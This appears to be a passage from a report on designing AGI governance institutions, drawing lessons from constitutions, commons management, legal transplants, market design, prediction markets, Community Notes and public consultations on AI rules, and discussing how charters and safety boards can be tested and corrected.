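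France's redrawing of its administrative map allows a cleaner comparison, because the choice of capital was close to accidental in some of the departments that replaced the old provinces in 1790. Chambru, Henry and Marx (2024), in *The Dynamic Consequences of State-Building*, found that being near a capital at first meant more taxation and law enforcement, and that in the long run the capitals got more public goods and grew faster. The National Assembly's plan therefore had lasting local effects. But the study compares towns that became capitals with towns that didn't, and a town can gain from having the prefect's office even if the country doesn't gain from the new map.

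### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are the closest historical parallel to an AGI charter, and we have a nearly complete count of them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to find every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, including the short-lived ones. They counted 792, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimate that more than half last less than 20 years. Another version of the paper puts the average lifespan at 17 years.

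Their explanation starts with a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. A war or an economic crisis makes the limits harder to obey. If the leader expects courts, rivals or the public to enforce the limits, he or she may accept them or try to change them lawfully. If lawful change is too hard, the leader may throw out the whole constitution. The chief executive of an AI company could easily be in this position when a rival is about to release a better model.

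*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) argues that constitutions last longer when many groups take part in adopting them, when the text is detailed and when it is fairly easy to amend. Drafters therefore have some influence over how long a constitution lasts, though other causes, such as the political surroundings, are beyond their control. The US Constitution is the oldest still in force, yet Ginsburg and Melton describe it as short on detail, very hard to change and the work of a small group who exceeded their instructions (reported in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival*, 2014).

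Norway's constitution, the second oldest, is a better model. Its parliament must wait until after an election to vote on a proposed amendment, which allows change but stops sitting politicians from quickly rewriting the limits on their own power. An AGI charter could copy this by letting one board propose an amendment and only its successor adopt it.

Very old constitutions are less impressive as evidence than they seem. The Local gives the number that have reached 100 years as 14 out of about 900. Suppose that all 900 were equally fragile, with half dying within 19 years, which means a risk of about 3.6% a year. Given enough time, about 23 of them would reach 100 by luck alone. Somebody who studied only those 23 could easily find features they had in common and take them for the secret of a long life. (Luck is a poorer explanation for the American case. Even if all 900 had started in 1789,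 the chance that any would still be in force today is only about one in seven.)

A constitution can also last a long time without being a success. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844, but its government stayed authoritarian almost throughout, so replacing the text changed little. In Chile, the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980 outlasted it. And when a leader amends away a limit on his own power, the constitution hasn't ended by the researchers' definition, and the amendment helps it last.

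### Drafts that never took effect

Even a complete table of how long constitutions last includes only those that were adopted. It therefore omits Iceland's 2011 draft and Chile's two recent drafts, although all three took a good deal of planning.

Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, and in 2010 voters elected 25 citizens to write a new constitution. The Supreme Court annulled the election over flaws in how officials had run it, so parliament appointed almost all of the same people to a council. They worked for four months in 2011, published drafts online, took comments from the public and agreed on a text unanimously. In a non-binding referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of those voting wanted it as the basis for a new constitution. But under the existing rules, parliament had to pass the change, face an election and then pass it again. Parliament never passed the draft even the first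 time, and the government that took office in 2013 dropped it.

Chile's first attempt followed mass protests in 2019. Nearly four-fifths of voters asked for a new constitution, and they elected a convention of 155 members with equal numbers of men and women and reserved seats for indigenous peoples. In September 2022, with voting compulsory, about 62% rejected the convention's 388-article draft. Voters then elected a second body, dominated by the right, and in December 2023 about 56% rejected its draft as well. Pinochet's constitution, much amended, is still in force.

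The convention met several of the standards set by Elkins and his co-authors, since it was broadly elected and wrote in detail. Those qualities may help a constitution last once people have accepted it, but they didn't persuade Chileans to accept this one. The detail probably lost votes, because each of the 388 articles gave somebody a reason to vote no. Iceland and Chile show that a design needs the acceptance of the people who hold power under the old rules, as in Iceland, or of the public, as in Chile. They don't show whether the rules would have worked. An AGI charter that needs a vote of shareholders or a legislature could also be rejected, and its drafters should include the chance of losing that vote when they estimate the chance that the design fails.

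### Principles read off surviving commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the rules by which villagers share pastures, forests and irrigation canals. She found communities that had managed such resources for centuries, although many economists had expected the users to ruin them unless the state or a private owner took over. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, and anyone could check this by counting the cows.

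In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from such cases:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit share the costs.
3. The people bound by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
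6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems build up from smaller ones in layers.

The name "design principles" can mislead, because nobody had used the principles to design the rules at Törbel or the other commons. Ostrom derived them from commons that had survived, and that alone can't show that the principles help. If 45 of 50 surviving commons had monitors, but so did 450 of 500 failed ones, the figures would give no evidence that monitors help commons survive.

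Later researchers looked at failures as well. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies and scored each from one to five on how far it supported the principles. The average was 3.73, a little short of "moderately supportive". Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, which means that much of the criticism was theoretical. The reviewers then took 77 cases from the detailed studies and checked whether each principle was present and whether the commons had succeeded. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The link was statistically significant at the 5% level for all of them except the last, on layers, which was significant only at the 10% level.

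This is the most encouraging evidence in the historical record because it compares successes with failures across forests, fisheries and irrigation. But it compares communities that already had the principles with communities that didn't. Neighbours who trust one another may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to look after a forest, in which case appointing monitors elsewhere won't create the same trust. The reviewers also accepted each author's judgement of what had succeeded, and many authors knew the outcome before they looked for the principles. An earlier version of the review was titled *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009). Better evidence would come from setting up new commons using the principles and comparing them with similar places that didn't use them.

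For AGI, the principles work best as a list of questions, such as who does the monitoring and whether the penalty for a first offence is small enough that somebody would impose it. The setting is quite different, though, because AGI could do permanent harm to people its developers will never meet. A villager who put too many cows on the pasture hurt neighbours he would see the next morning, and the grass grew back.

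### Borrowed law and foreign armies

Unlike Ostrom's villages, which wrote their own rules, most countries got much of their law from elsewhere. In a 2003 article on what they called the transplant effect, Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries, separating those that had developed their own law from those that had imported it. They divided the importers into countries that adapted the foreign law or already knew its principles and countries that had it imposed on them. Courts and contracts worked worse in this second group. How the law arrived mattered more than whether it came from England, France or Germany.

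The finding suggests that when a charter is copied from one company or country to another, adapting the text deserves as much effort as choosing it. But researchers judge long afterwards which countries adapted their borrowed law, and knowing that a country like Japan prospered makes it easier to see careful adaptation there. Colonial powers also did much of the transplanting, and conquest damages courts in ways that have little to do with the wording of a code.

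Prussia allows a closer test, because the French imposed similar law on regions with different cultures. Lecce and Ogliari (2019), in *Institutional transplant and cultural proximity*, found that the reforms did more good in areas culturally closer to France. They measured closeness mainly by the share of people who weren't Protestants. But the less Protestant areas under French rule lay mostly in the west, which was already richer. When Edwards controlled for that, the estimated effects of both the reforms and culture disappeared.

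People who think institutions can be designed often cite West Germany and Japan after 1945, and Acemoglu and colleagues name both as successes of imposed reform. American officials wrote most of Japan's constitution in about a week in early 1946, and nobody has amended it since it took effect in 1947. But an occupying army backed the constitution for its first five years, when Japanese politicians who disliked the text were least able to get rid of it. A company that writes its own charter starts without that kind of enforcement.

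## What designed markets, votes and forecasts have achieved in use

The strongest evidence that people can design a working method for combining preferences or judgements comes from institutions smaller than a national constitution. These are easier to judge because they run repeatedly. A clearinghouse that places doctors in jobs produces results every March, and a government that sells radio licences badly can change the rules before the next sale. Nobody can rerun the adoption of Japan's constitution without the occupying army to see whether it would still have lasted.

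### Matching new doctors to hospitals

American medical graduates must work as hospital residents before they can practise alone. In the 1940s hospitals competed for students by hiring earlier and earlier, eventually signing contracts two years ahead. When medical schools made them wait, some hospitals phoned students with an offer and demanded an answer before the call ended. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), or the Match. Applicants rank the hospitals that interviewed them, hospitals rank the applicants, and a fixed procedure uses these rankings to assign applicants to hospitals.

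The aim is a stable result, in which no applicant and hospital prefer each other to the matches they got. Such a pair would have a reason to make a private deal, and enough private deals would ruin the clearinghouse. The procedure is called deferred acceptance. Suppose three applicants and three hospitals, each hospital with one job, submit these lists.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
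|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hill | City | Lakeside |
| Ben | City | Hill | Lakeside |
| Cara | Hill | Lakeside | City |
| City | Cara | Ana | Ben |
| Lakeside | Ana | Cara | Ben |
| Hill | Ben | Cara | Ana |

1. Ana and Cara apply to Hill, and Ben applies to City. Hill prefers Cara, so it holds her application and rejects Ana. City holds Ben's.
2. Ana applies to City, which prefers her to Ben and rejects him.
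3. Ben applies to Hill, which prefers him to Cara and rejects her.
4. Cara applies to Lakeside, which has nobody. No one is left without a job, so the held applications become final.

All three applicants get their second choice. Ana would rather be at Hill, but Hill prefers Ben, so she can't make a private deal there. Ben and Cara can't make private deals with their first choices either, for the same reason.

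The outcome depends on which side proposes. If the hospitals make the offers, City picks Cara, Lakeside picks Ana and Hill picks Ben. Nobody gets more than one offer, so the procedure stops at once. This result is also stable, but now every hospital gets its first choice, while Ana and Cara get their last.

The Match mostly used the hospitals' version until the 1990s, when students began to suspect that it favoured hospitals and that they could do better by submitting false rankings. The NRMP's board commissioned a new procedure from the economist Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson, in which applicants propose. In a simple market, no applicant can then gain by lying. (The theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that members may have any preferences over the whole outcome, and applicants here care only about their own job.)

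In the real market, about 4% of applicants were in couples who wanted two jobs near each other, and with couples a stable result may not exist. No theorem established how often that would happen. Roth and Peranson tested the new procedure on lists from earlier years, as they describe in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*. It found a stable result every time and changed the job of only about one applicant in a thousand. The Match first used it in March 1998.

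In 2026, the Match filled 41,482 of 44,344 positions, or 93.5% (NRMP, 2026). Of the 1,258 couples who took part, 93.0% matched (NRMP, *2026 Match by the Number*, 2026).

Since the redesign changed so few jobs, most of the credit belongs to the clearinghouse of the 1950s. Its founders arrived at their procedure by trial and error, about a decade before David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the theory in 1962. So the best-known success of market design was partly an evolved institution that economists later understood and improved. Other clearinghouses are better evidence for the design than the Match's long life. *Market Design and Maintenance* (Roth, 2023) recounts that in Britain's National Health Service, clearinghouses with unstable procedures tended to fail, with some exceptions.

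Roth adds that the 1998 procedure has run without incident, but that the market around it has needed repairs. Electronic forms made it so easy to apply everywhere that hospitals could no longer read all the applications properly. Many specialties now let applicants signal real interest to a limited number of programmes. Orthopaedic surgery allows 30 signals, and its programme directors say they wouldn't interview even a very strong applicant who hadn't sent them one.

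Critics say the Match does harm that its fill rate doesn't measure. *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report, calls it a monopoly that holds down pay. Residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, while nurse practitioners had a median wage of $132,050. Applicants can't bargain, and if they refuse an assigned job, the NRMP can bar them from later matches for one to three years or permanently. Congress protected the arrangement from antitrust suits in 2004. In April 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to remove that protection (Perlman 2026, *Bill Floated To Nix Medical Residency Antitrust Exemption*). The NRMP (2025) had already replied that the committee's inquiry rested on significant misunderstandings.

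The Match may not have caused the pay gap, which could also arise because residents are in training and can't get a licence any other way. In 2003 Muriel Niederle and Roth compared medical fellowships that used a match with fellowships that didn't and found no difference in pay. Roth had helped to design the Match, so an independent study would be more convincing. The Match was never meant to set fair wages, and an institution can achieve its stated aim while having other effects that people reasonably object to.

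### Swapping kidneys

Many people with kidney failure have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney, but their body would reject it. If Ana's husband can donate to Ben, and Ben's sister can donate to Ana, a swap helps both patients. Nearly every country bans paying for kidneys, so an exchange has to work without prices.

An American hospital carried out the country's first kidney swap in 2001. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver then worked out how to find swaps in a large pool of patients, and helped surgeons start a programme for New England. Their first plan included swaps among many pairs of patients and donors, but the surgeons would accept only swaps between two pairs. All the operations in a swap had to happen at once, so that no donor could back out after their relative had received a kidney, and a swap between three pairs would need six operating teams.

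The repair was to start with a volunteer who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. That kidney goes to a patient whose relative gives to the next patient, and so on along a chain. Every patient receives a kidney before their own relative gives one, so if somebody backs out, no family has given a kidney without receiving one. The operations can therefore take place months apart. Chains came to account for about 90% of transplants on the largest American platform. In 2024, 23.4% of the 6,419 American transplants from living donors came through exchanges, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. That is about 1,500 people, many of whom would otherwise have waited for a kidney from a deceased donor.

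The hospitals' incentives have been harder to fix. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital. Hospitals often paired the patients and donors who were easiest to match, although those donors could do more good in a national pool by enabling transplants for patients who are hard to match. A hospital that joins a national platform bears most of the cost and gets only part of the benefit. The paper estimated that solving these problems would increase exchange transplants by 30–63%. It proposed either a points system that rewards hospitals for the extra transplants their patients and donors make possible, or a legal duty to take part.

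Britain has a national scheme for kidney swaps, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25* records that 72% of the transplants the scheme identifies go ahead. Even after a computer finds the best set of swaps, a donor's illness can prevent a transplant.

### Selling the airwaves

New Zealand sold rights to radio frequencies by sealed bid in 1990, under a rule that economists admire. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. As with the Clarke tax, winners can't lower what they pay by misreporting, so bidders do best to bid what the licence is worth to them.

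Bidders' valuations were very far apart. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* lists bids for one lot that include $307,700 from one company and $45,000 from another. The economist John McMillan later reported much wider gaps. One company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, the next-highest bid. Another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Advisers had predicted revenue of NZ$240 million, but the government got NZ$36 million.

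The licences may still have gone to the companies that valued them most, as the theory predicts. But the theory doesn't guarantee a second serious bidder, and voters could see exactly how much money the government had given up. A minimum price would have prevented the worst cases. The government later made winners pay their own bids, and it held its first open auction in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

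The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences in 1994, using a design that economists had helped write. The auctions offered many licences at once over many rounds, so a bidder who found one city too expensive could switch to another. Bidders who sat out early rounds could bid on less later, which stopped them from waiting to see what others would do. The first sale, of ten licences for paging services, raised $617 million.

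Bidders soon used the rules in ways nobody had intended. In a sale that began in 1996, US West wanted a rival to stop bidding on lot 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. It outbid the rival elsewhere with bids that ended in the digits 378, and the rival stopped bidding on the lot. The FCC then made bidders choose from a list of round amounts. It also stopped letting small companies pay in instalments after several had bid billions and gone bankrupt. With repairs like these, the same basic approach has been used for far larger sums. An auction with 57 bidders that ended in 2021 sold all 5,684 licences for $80.9 billion, according to Next TV's *FCC's C-Band Auction Ends on $80,916,832,754 High Note*.

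The incentive auction of 2016–17 was harder because television stations already held the frequencies that phone companies wanted. The FCC ran two linked auctions. In one, it lowered the price it offered stations for their channels until only as many as it needed were still willing to sell. In the other, phone companies bid for the frequencies those stations would give up. If the bids were too low to pay the stations, the FCC aimed to free fewer frequencies and tried again.

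| Stage | Spectrum to clear (MHz) | Stations' price ($ billion) | Phone companies' bids ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 84 | 10.1 | 19.8 |

Fortune (2017) reported that the auction raised far less than many analysts had forecast, and Kelley Drye's *FCC Announces the Results of the $19.8 Billion Broadcast Incentive Auction* (2017) compares the total with the nearly $45 billion that another auction had raised two years earlier. A comment in TVNewsCheck's *Incentive Auction Ending At $18 Billion* (2017) blamed delay and complexity, among other things, for the failure to sell 42 MHz that stations had been willing to give up. But the main aim was to move spectrum to more valuable uses, and the auction probably did that, since phone companies paid almost twice what the stations accepted. The rule also worked as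 intended in the three stages that failed, because the government never had to buy channels that it couldn't resell.

### Forecasts that people bet on

A prediction market combines judgements about the future. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if, say, a product ships by June. If the price is 70 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 70%. Anyone with better information can profit by trading, which moves the price closer to the truth.

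Several companies have run prediction markets among their own staff. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company, and found that their forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' experts, even though the markets had few traders and small prizes. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google's traders were too optimistic about Google, especially new employees and especially on days when the share price was rising. People who sat within a few feet of one another also traded alike, so their errors were less independent than the number of traders would suggest.

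Yet the companies stopped using the markets, according to a remark by the economist Robin Hanson reported in Information Transfer Economics (2015). The builder of a later market at Google gives one reason in Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Employees were forecasting whether Google would add a language model to Gmail by spring 2023, but executives would rather have known whether Microsoft was about to do the same in Outlook, so even accurate forecasts could fail to help anyone make a decision.

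Public prediction markets hold much more money, which gives some people a reason to change the facts or the reporting. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that in March 2026 a reporter in Israel described an Iranian missile strike, and gamblers demanded that he rewrite the story so their bets would pay out. One who had bet $900,000 threatened his life. A market on whether an AI model had caused a serious accident would put the same pressure on whoever wrote the accident report.

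### Vote on goals, bet on policies

Hanson's solution to unused forecasts is to make them binding. Under futarchy, which he first proposed in 1996, people vote on goals and market prices determine which policies to adopt. Suppose voters agree on an index of national welfare from 0 to 100, and somebody proposes a new law. Traders in one market bet on what the index will be if the law passes, and traders in a second market bet on what it will be if the law fails. If the prices are 62 and 58 respectively, the law passes. Trades in the second market are cancelled, and traders in the first are paid years later according to the actual index.

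These prices can mislead when the people deciding know more than the traders. Suppose a board pauses AGI development only when secret safety tests go badly. After bad tests, the index would be 40 with a pause and 20 without one. After good tests, it would be 70. Traders who understand the board's habits will price the index at 40 if the board pauses and 70 if it doesn't. Pausing then seems harmful, although it doubles the index whenever the board chooses it. Publishing the test results before trading ends would remove most of this distortion, but companies might have good reasons to keep some results secret.

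Hanson's *My Best Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2026) says that organisations have been reluctant to try decision markets and began trials only in the last few years. Most trials are in DAOs, which can program their treasuries to follow the market. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, or about $2.3 million each on average, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. The usual goal is to raise the price of the DAO's own token, which is easy to measure and is what most holders want. Citizens would find it much harder to agree on an index of welfare, and whoever wrote the index would have a great deal of power.

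In *Power Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that chief executives of ordinary companies block futarchy, even where the markets would make the company more profitable, because they would lose control over important choices. If he is right, the chief executive of an AI company would be especially unwilling to let a market decide when to release a model.

### Notes that opponents agree on

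Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers write short corrections under misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and software shows everybody the notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, because a simple vote would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked.

It does this by fitting a formula to all the ratings. The predicted rating of a note is roughly a baseline, plus the rater's generosity, plus the note's quality score, plus the rater's leaning multiplied by the note's leaning. The software infers leanings from who tends to agree with whom, with no data on who is on the left or right. When one camp rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the leanings explain most of the ratings and the quality score stays low.

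Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other, leaving aside the baseline and differences in generosity. The first note gets approval from 72 of the 80 and none of the 20, and the second from 48 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. The first note has more approvals in total, 72 to 60. But its approval rates in the two camps are 90% and 0%, which average 45%, while the second note's rate is 60% in both, so the second note gets the higher quality score.

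The notes that are published seem to be good. A 2024 study in JAMA rated 97.5% of 205 notes about covid vaccines as accurate. A 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that people reposted a post about 46% less after it received a note than they otherwise would have. But most of a post's spread usually happens before the note appears, so the effect over the post's whole life was much smaller.

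The weakness of X's system is that many accurate notes never appear. Before the 2024 American election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts for which somebody had written an accurate note. X showed no note on 209 of them. Requiring agreement across camps protects people from one-sided notes, but it also blocks a note when one camp refuses to accept a correction. A safety board with the same rule could easily publish uncontroversial warnings but have trouble publishing one that a large company disputes.

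X publishes the software and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. The company has also changed the system to fix problems, for example by requiring new volunteers to show they can rate notes well before they write their own. But X's owner, Elon Musk, can change the rules whenever he likes. In February 2025 he complained that governments and news organisations were gaming the notes and said he was working on a fix.

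### Asking the public about AI

In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. The answers mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some of the respondents' preferences and declined others. This was closer to a consultation than a vote, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

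An earlier experiment by Anthropic went further. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained a small model on them. The model did about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on the company's principles, and showed less social bias. This is evidence that a company can turn public votes into working rules for a model. The experiment had a modest effect on the commercial product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disabled people.

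Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", a language model named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to mediate between people and help them find a position they could share. More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments, which were published in *Science* in 2024. In groups of about five, they wrote their opinions on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. The model drafted several group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and used a voting rule to choose a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the model revised it.

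Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and group members agreed more with one another afterwards. Results were similar in a sample of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, so a professional might have done better. Group members who share a false belief can also agree on a statement that repeats it.

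Researchers have since mostly studied where such tools could be useful. In a later essay, members of the team argued that AI mediators could let far more people deliberate than a citizens' assembly has room for, but warned that the mediator's errors and biases would then spread further. In a related experiment, Sara Fish and colleagues had a language model condense the views of 100 Americans on personalised chatbots into five statements. Ninety-three people in a second group of 100 said one of the statements represented them mostly or perfectly. None of these experiments tested whether a government or company would do something it disliked because a panel had asked for it.

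### What the successes had in common

Five conditions recur in these cases. The aim was narrow enough to measure. The organisers knew who was taking part. The process ran often, so people could learn from mistakes. Somebody other than the participants could enforce the result. A single bad result did limited harm to society. The table compares the main cases with a board that decides whether to release AGI models.

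| | Narrow aim | Known participants | Frequent repetition | Outside enforcer | Low stakes each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical match | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spectrum auctions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Company prediction markets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Community Notes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AGI release board | No | Yes | Partly | Only if a law provides one | No |

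Like Ostrom's principles, this list comes mostly from designs that lasted, so it can't prove that the conditions cause success. The differences between the cases are more informative, and they suggest that an outside enforcer may matter more than low stakes. In American kidney exchange, nobody could make hospitals use a national platform, and most swaps stayed inside one hospital. In the company markets, nobody had to act on the forecasts, and the companies dropped the markets. Spectrum auctions have high stakes and still work, probably because a company that doesn't pay doesn't get the licence.

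AGI governance has known participants, since few companies can train the most advanced models. It also has some repetition, because companies release new models every few months, though lessons from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. But its goal of deciding well for everyone is much less precise than the hospital match's goal of filling jobs without leaving a reason for private deals. And if a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, the mistake can't be corrected in the next year's round, as a mistake in the hospital match can.

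### Extending a design step by step

Supporters of designed institutions can reply that earlier designers started with easier problems. The FCC sold ten paging licences before it tried to rearrange the television channels. Kidney exchanges began with two donor-patient pairs and grew into long chains once surgeons trusted the method. An AGI body could likewise start with the parts of its work that have a narrow aim. For example, a clearinghouse could match AI companies with safety auditors each year, which would give auditors less reason to go easy on a company in the hope of being rehired. A forecasting market could estimate how many serious security breaches the companies will report next quarter, and anyone could check the estimate when the quarter ended.

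This is a sensible way to begin, but the trials would all be low-stakes. Ten successful years of matching auditors would be little evidence of whether a company would obey an order to hold back its most profitable model.

A more basic objection is that a vote or forecast has no effect until somebody has to act on it. Suppose a market puts the chance of a serious accident from a new model at 30%. If the company's charter only requires the board to "consider" the forecast, the directors can release the model anyway. A charter that blocks any release when the forecast is above 5% would bind them, but it would also give the company a strong reason to push the forecast down. With $50 billion at stake, losing $20 million on bets to move a small market would be cheap. The rule would need enough informed traders betting against the company to make manipulation expensive, and a court or agency able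 to stop the release if the company ignored the forecast.

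## Testing a design and correcting it after launch

Suppose a charter blocks any release when the accident forecast is above 5%, and a court can enforce it. The limit might still be too strict, or the traders might all have overlooked the same danger. The drafters can't know this beforehand, but they can decide who may change the limit, how quickly and on what evidence. A middle position in the dispute about design holds that people can design the means of correcting an institution even if nobody can specify its final form.

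The philosopher Karl Popper defended a similar approach in the 1940s. He favored piecemeal engineering and rejected utopian engineering, which starts from a blueprint for a whole society. A piecemeal reformer changes one institution, compares the results with what he expected and looks out for side effects. If he changed everything at once, he couldn't tell which change had caused which result. This is one reason the French reforms in Germany, which came as a package, are so hard to judge.

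Popper's method works only for mistakes that people can notice and survive. A company can bring back a safety test that it dropped too soon, but it can't recall model weights after publishing them, so it has to get the decision to publish right the first time.

### Running several trials side by side

Trying one reform after another is slow. Under polycentric governance, many overlapping decision-making centres try different rules at the same time and can copy one another. This speeds up learning, but it improves the rules only if the centres with better rules grow faster or attract more imitators.

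*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to separate competition between groups from competition within them. Suppose two AI companies each have 100 research teams. Some teams report safety problems promptly, which slows them down, so inside each company the teams that keep quiet expand faster. But customers prefer the company with more teams that report problems, so that company grows faster.

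| | Reporting teams before | Other teams before | Reporting teams after | Other teams after | Reporting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 80 | 20 | 120 | 32 | 80% → 79% |
| Second company | 20 | 80 | 18 | 80 | 20% → 18% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 138 | 112 | 50% → 55% |

Prompt reporting becomes slightly less common within each company but more common overall. If customers couldn't tell the companies apart, and teams in both grew at the second company's rates, the overall share would fall to 47%. Polycentric trial therefore works only if customers, insurers or officials can see which company has the better rules. It also does little to protect bystanders, because an epidemic caused by one company's lax rules would infect people everywhere.

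### Keeping a charter open to repair

Drafters can make a single charter correctable in several ways, each with drawbacks. The simplest is a pilot, in which a safety board might make decisions about a company's smaller models for a year before it makes them about the largest. This delays the board's authority over the largest models by a year, and a company that knows when the pilot ends can behave well until then. Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, argues that experiments usually run for a short time in controlled settings, so they favor whatever produces quick results. He mentions development projects that succeeded in narrow trials and failed afterwards.

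Giving the board its powers in stages spreads the risk over a longer period. The board might begin with a right to see test results, later gain the power to delay a release by 30 days, and only then be able to forbid one. But the board is weakest at the start, and if the forecasts with the shortest timelines are right, the dangerous model could arrive during the first stage. If the company decides when the board is ready for more power, it will never think so, while a fixed timetable would give full powers even to a board that the company had captured.

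A sunset clause ends the board's powers on a set date unless somebody renews them. Renewal can become a formality. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A useful institution can also expire shortly before it is needed. In 1811 Congress refused by a single vote in each chamber to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States. War with Britain began the next year, the government struggled to borrow, and in 1816 Congress created a second bank. For an AGI board, the most important detail is what happens after its powers expire. If the company can then release what it likes, its lobbyists only need to delay the vote, but if all releases stop until somebody renews the board, the company has a reason to want the vote held on time.

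The amendment threshold determines how easily people can change the charter. If a five-member board needs *k* votes to amend, anyone who controls *k* members can rewrite the charter, and anyone who controls 6 − *k* can block a repair. Raising the threshold from three to four means that a rewrite takes four members instead of three, but a repair can be blocked by two instead of three, so no threshold makes both hard. Drafters could require four votes to weaken a safety rule and three to strengthen one, but the company's lawyers would then describe weakenings as clarifications to avoid the four-vote requirement.

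An appeal corrects a single decision rather than a rule, and it can do harm if only one side may appeal. The board of five described earlier, deciding by simple majority, releases about 16% of unsafe models and holds back about 16% of safe ones. If the company appeals every refusal to a second panel that is just as accurate and judges independently, the share of safe models held back falls to 3%, but the share of unsafe models released rises to 30%. If instead only outsiders can appeal, and they challenge every release, 3% of unsafe models are released and 30% of safe ones are held back. If both sides always appeal, the second panel decides every case and the first board's decisions have no effect. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that appeals can repeat the original bias unless the people who hear them are truly independent. A panel that reads the same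 faulty safety report as the board will mostly confirm the board's mistakes.

### Can experts see what their models omit?

All these devices depend on somebody noticing that the design has gone wrong, and Weyl thinks designers are badly placed to do so. He argues that a formal model has to leave things out to be useful, and that it tends to leave out whatever the designers' own social circle doesn't experience. Outsiders know about the gap, but they can report it only through the channels the designers allow, such as votes, bets or survey answers, while the designers talk freely to one another in seminars and papers. If the public may judge only final results, nobody will reconsider the design until after the disaster has happened.

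Weyl proposes giving up some optimality for what he calls legibility, meaning that people without technical training can understand a design well enough to criticise it. He doubts that legibility can ever be fully formalised.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021) that critics of experts always cite the same few failures, such as Soviet collective farms and the planned city of Brasília. He argued that one could describe compulsory vaccination, court-ordered school desegregation and the American interstate highways in the same hostile terms. He also pointed out that Brasília's architect never tested his design as modern technocrats recommend, by building a trial village and a control village and comparing them.

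Alexander also thinks Weyl conflates several questions: whether a plan comes from above, whether experts or the public choose it, and whether a fixed mechanism or human judgement makes each decision. He defends mechanisms because they restrict people. A formula for drawing electoral districts may be crude, but everybody can inspect it, and parties can't manipulate it as easily as they can a committee. Adding judgement can also make results worse, as when doctors who used a statistical rule as an aid in diagnosing psychosis usually did worse than the rule alone.

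In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl accepted that he had got some facts wrong and that there were serious limits to his research on the "rationalists", the online community he had attacked and to which Alexander belongs. He pointed out that he is a mechanism designer himself and had meant his essay partly as self-criticism. He also admitted that he had once equated democracy with one person, one vote. But he rejected some of Alexander's examples, arguing that school desegregation, for instance, followed decades of campaigning by the people it affected.

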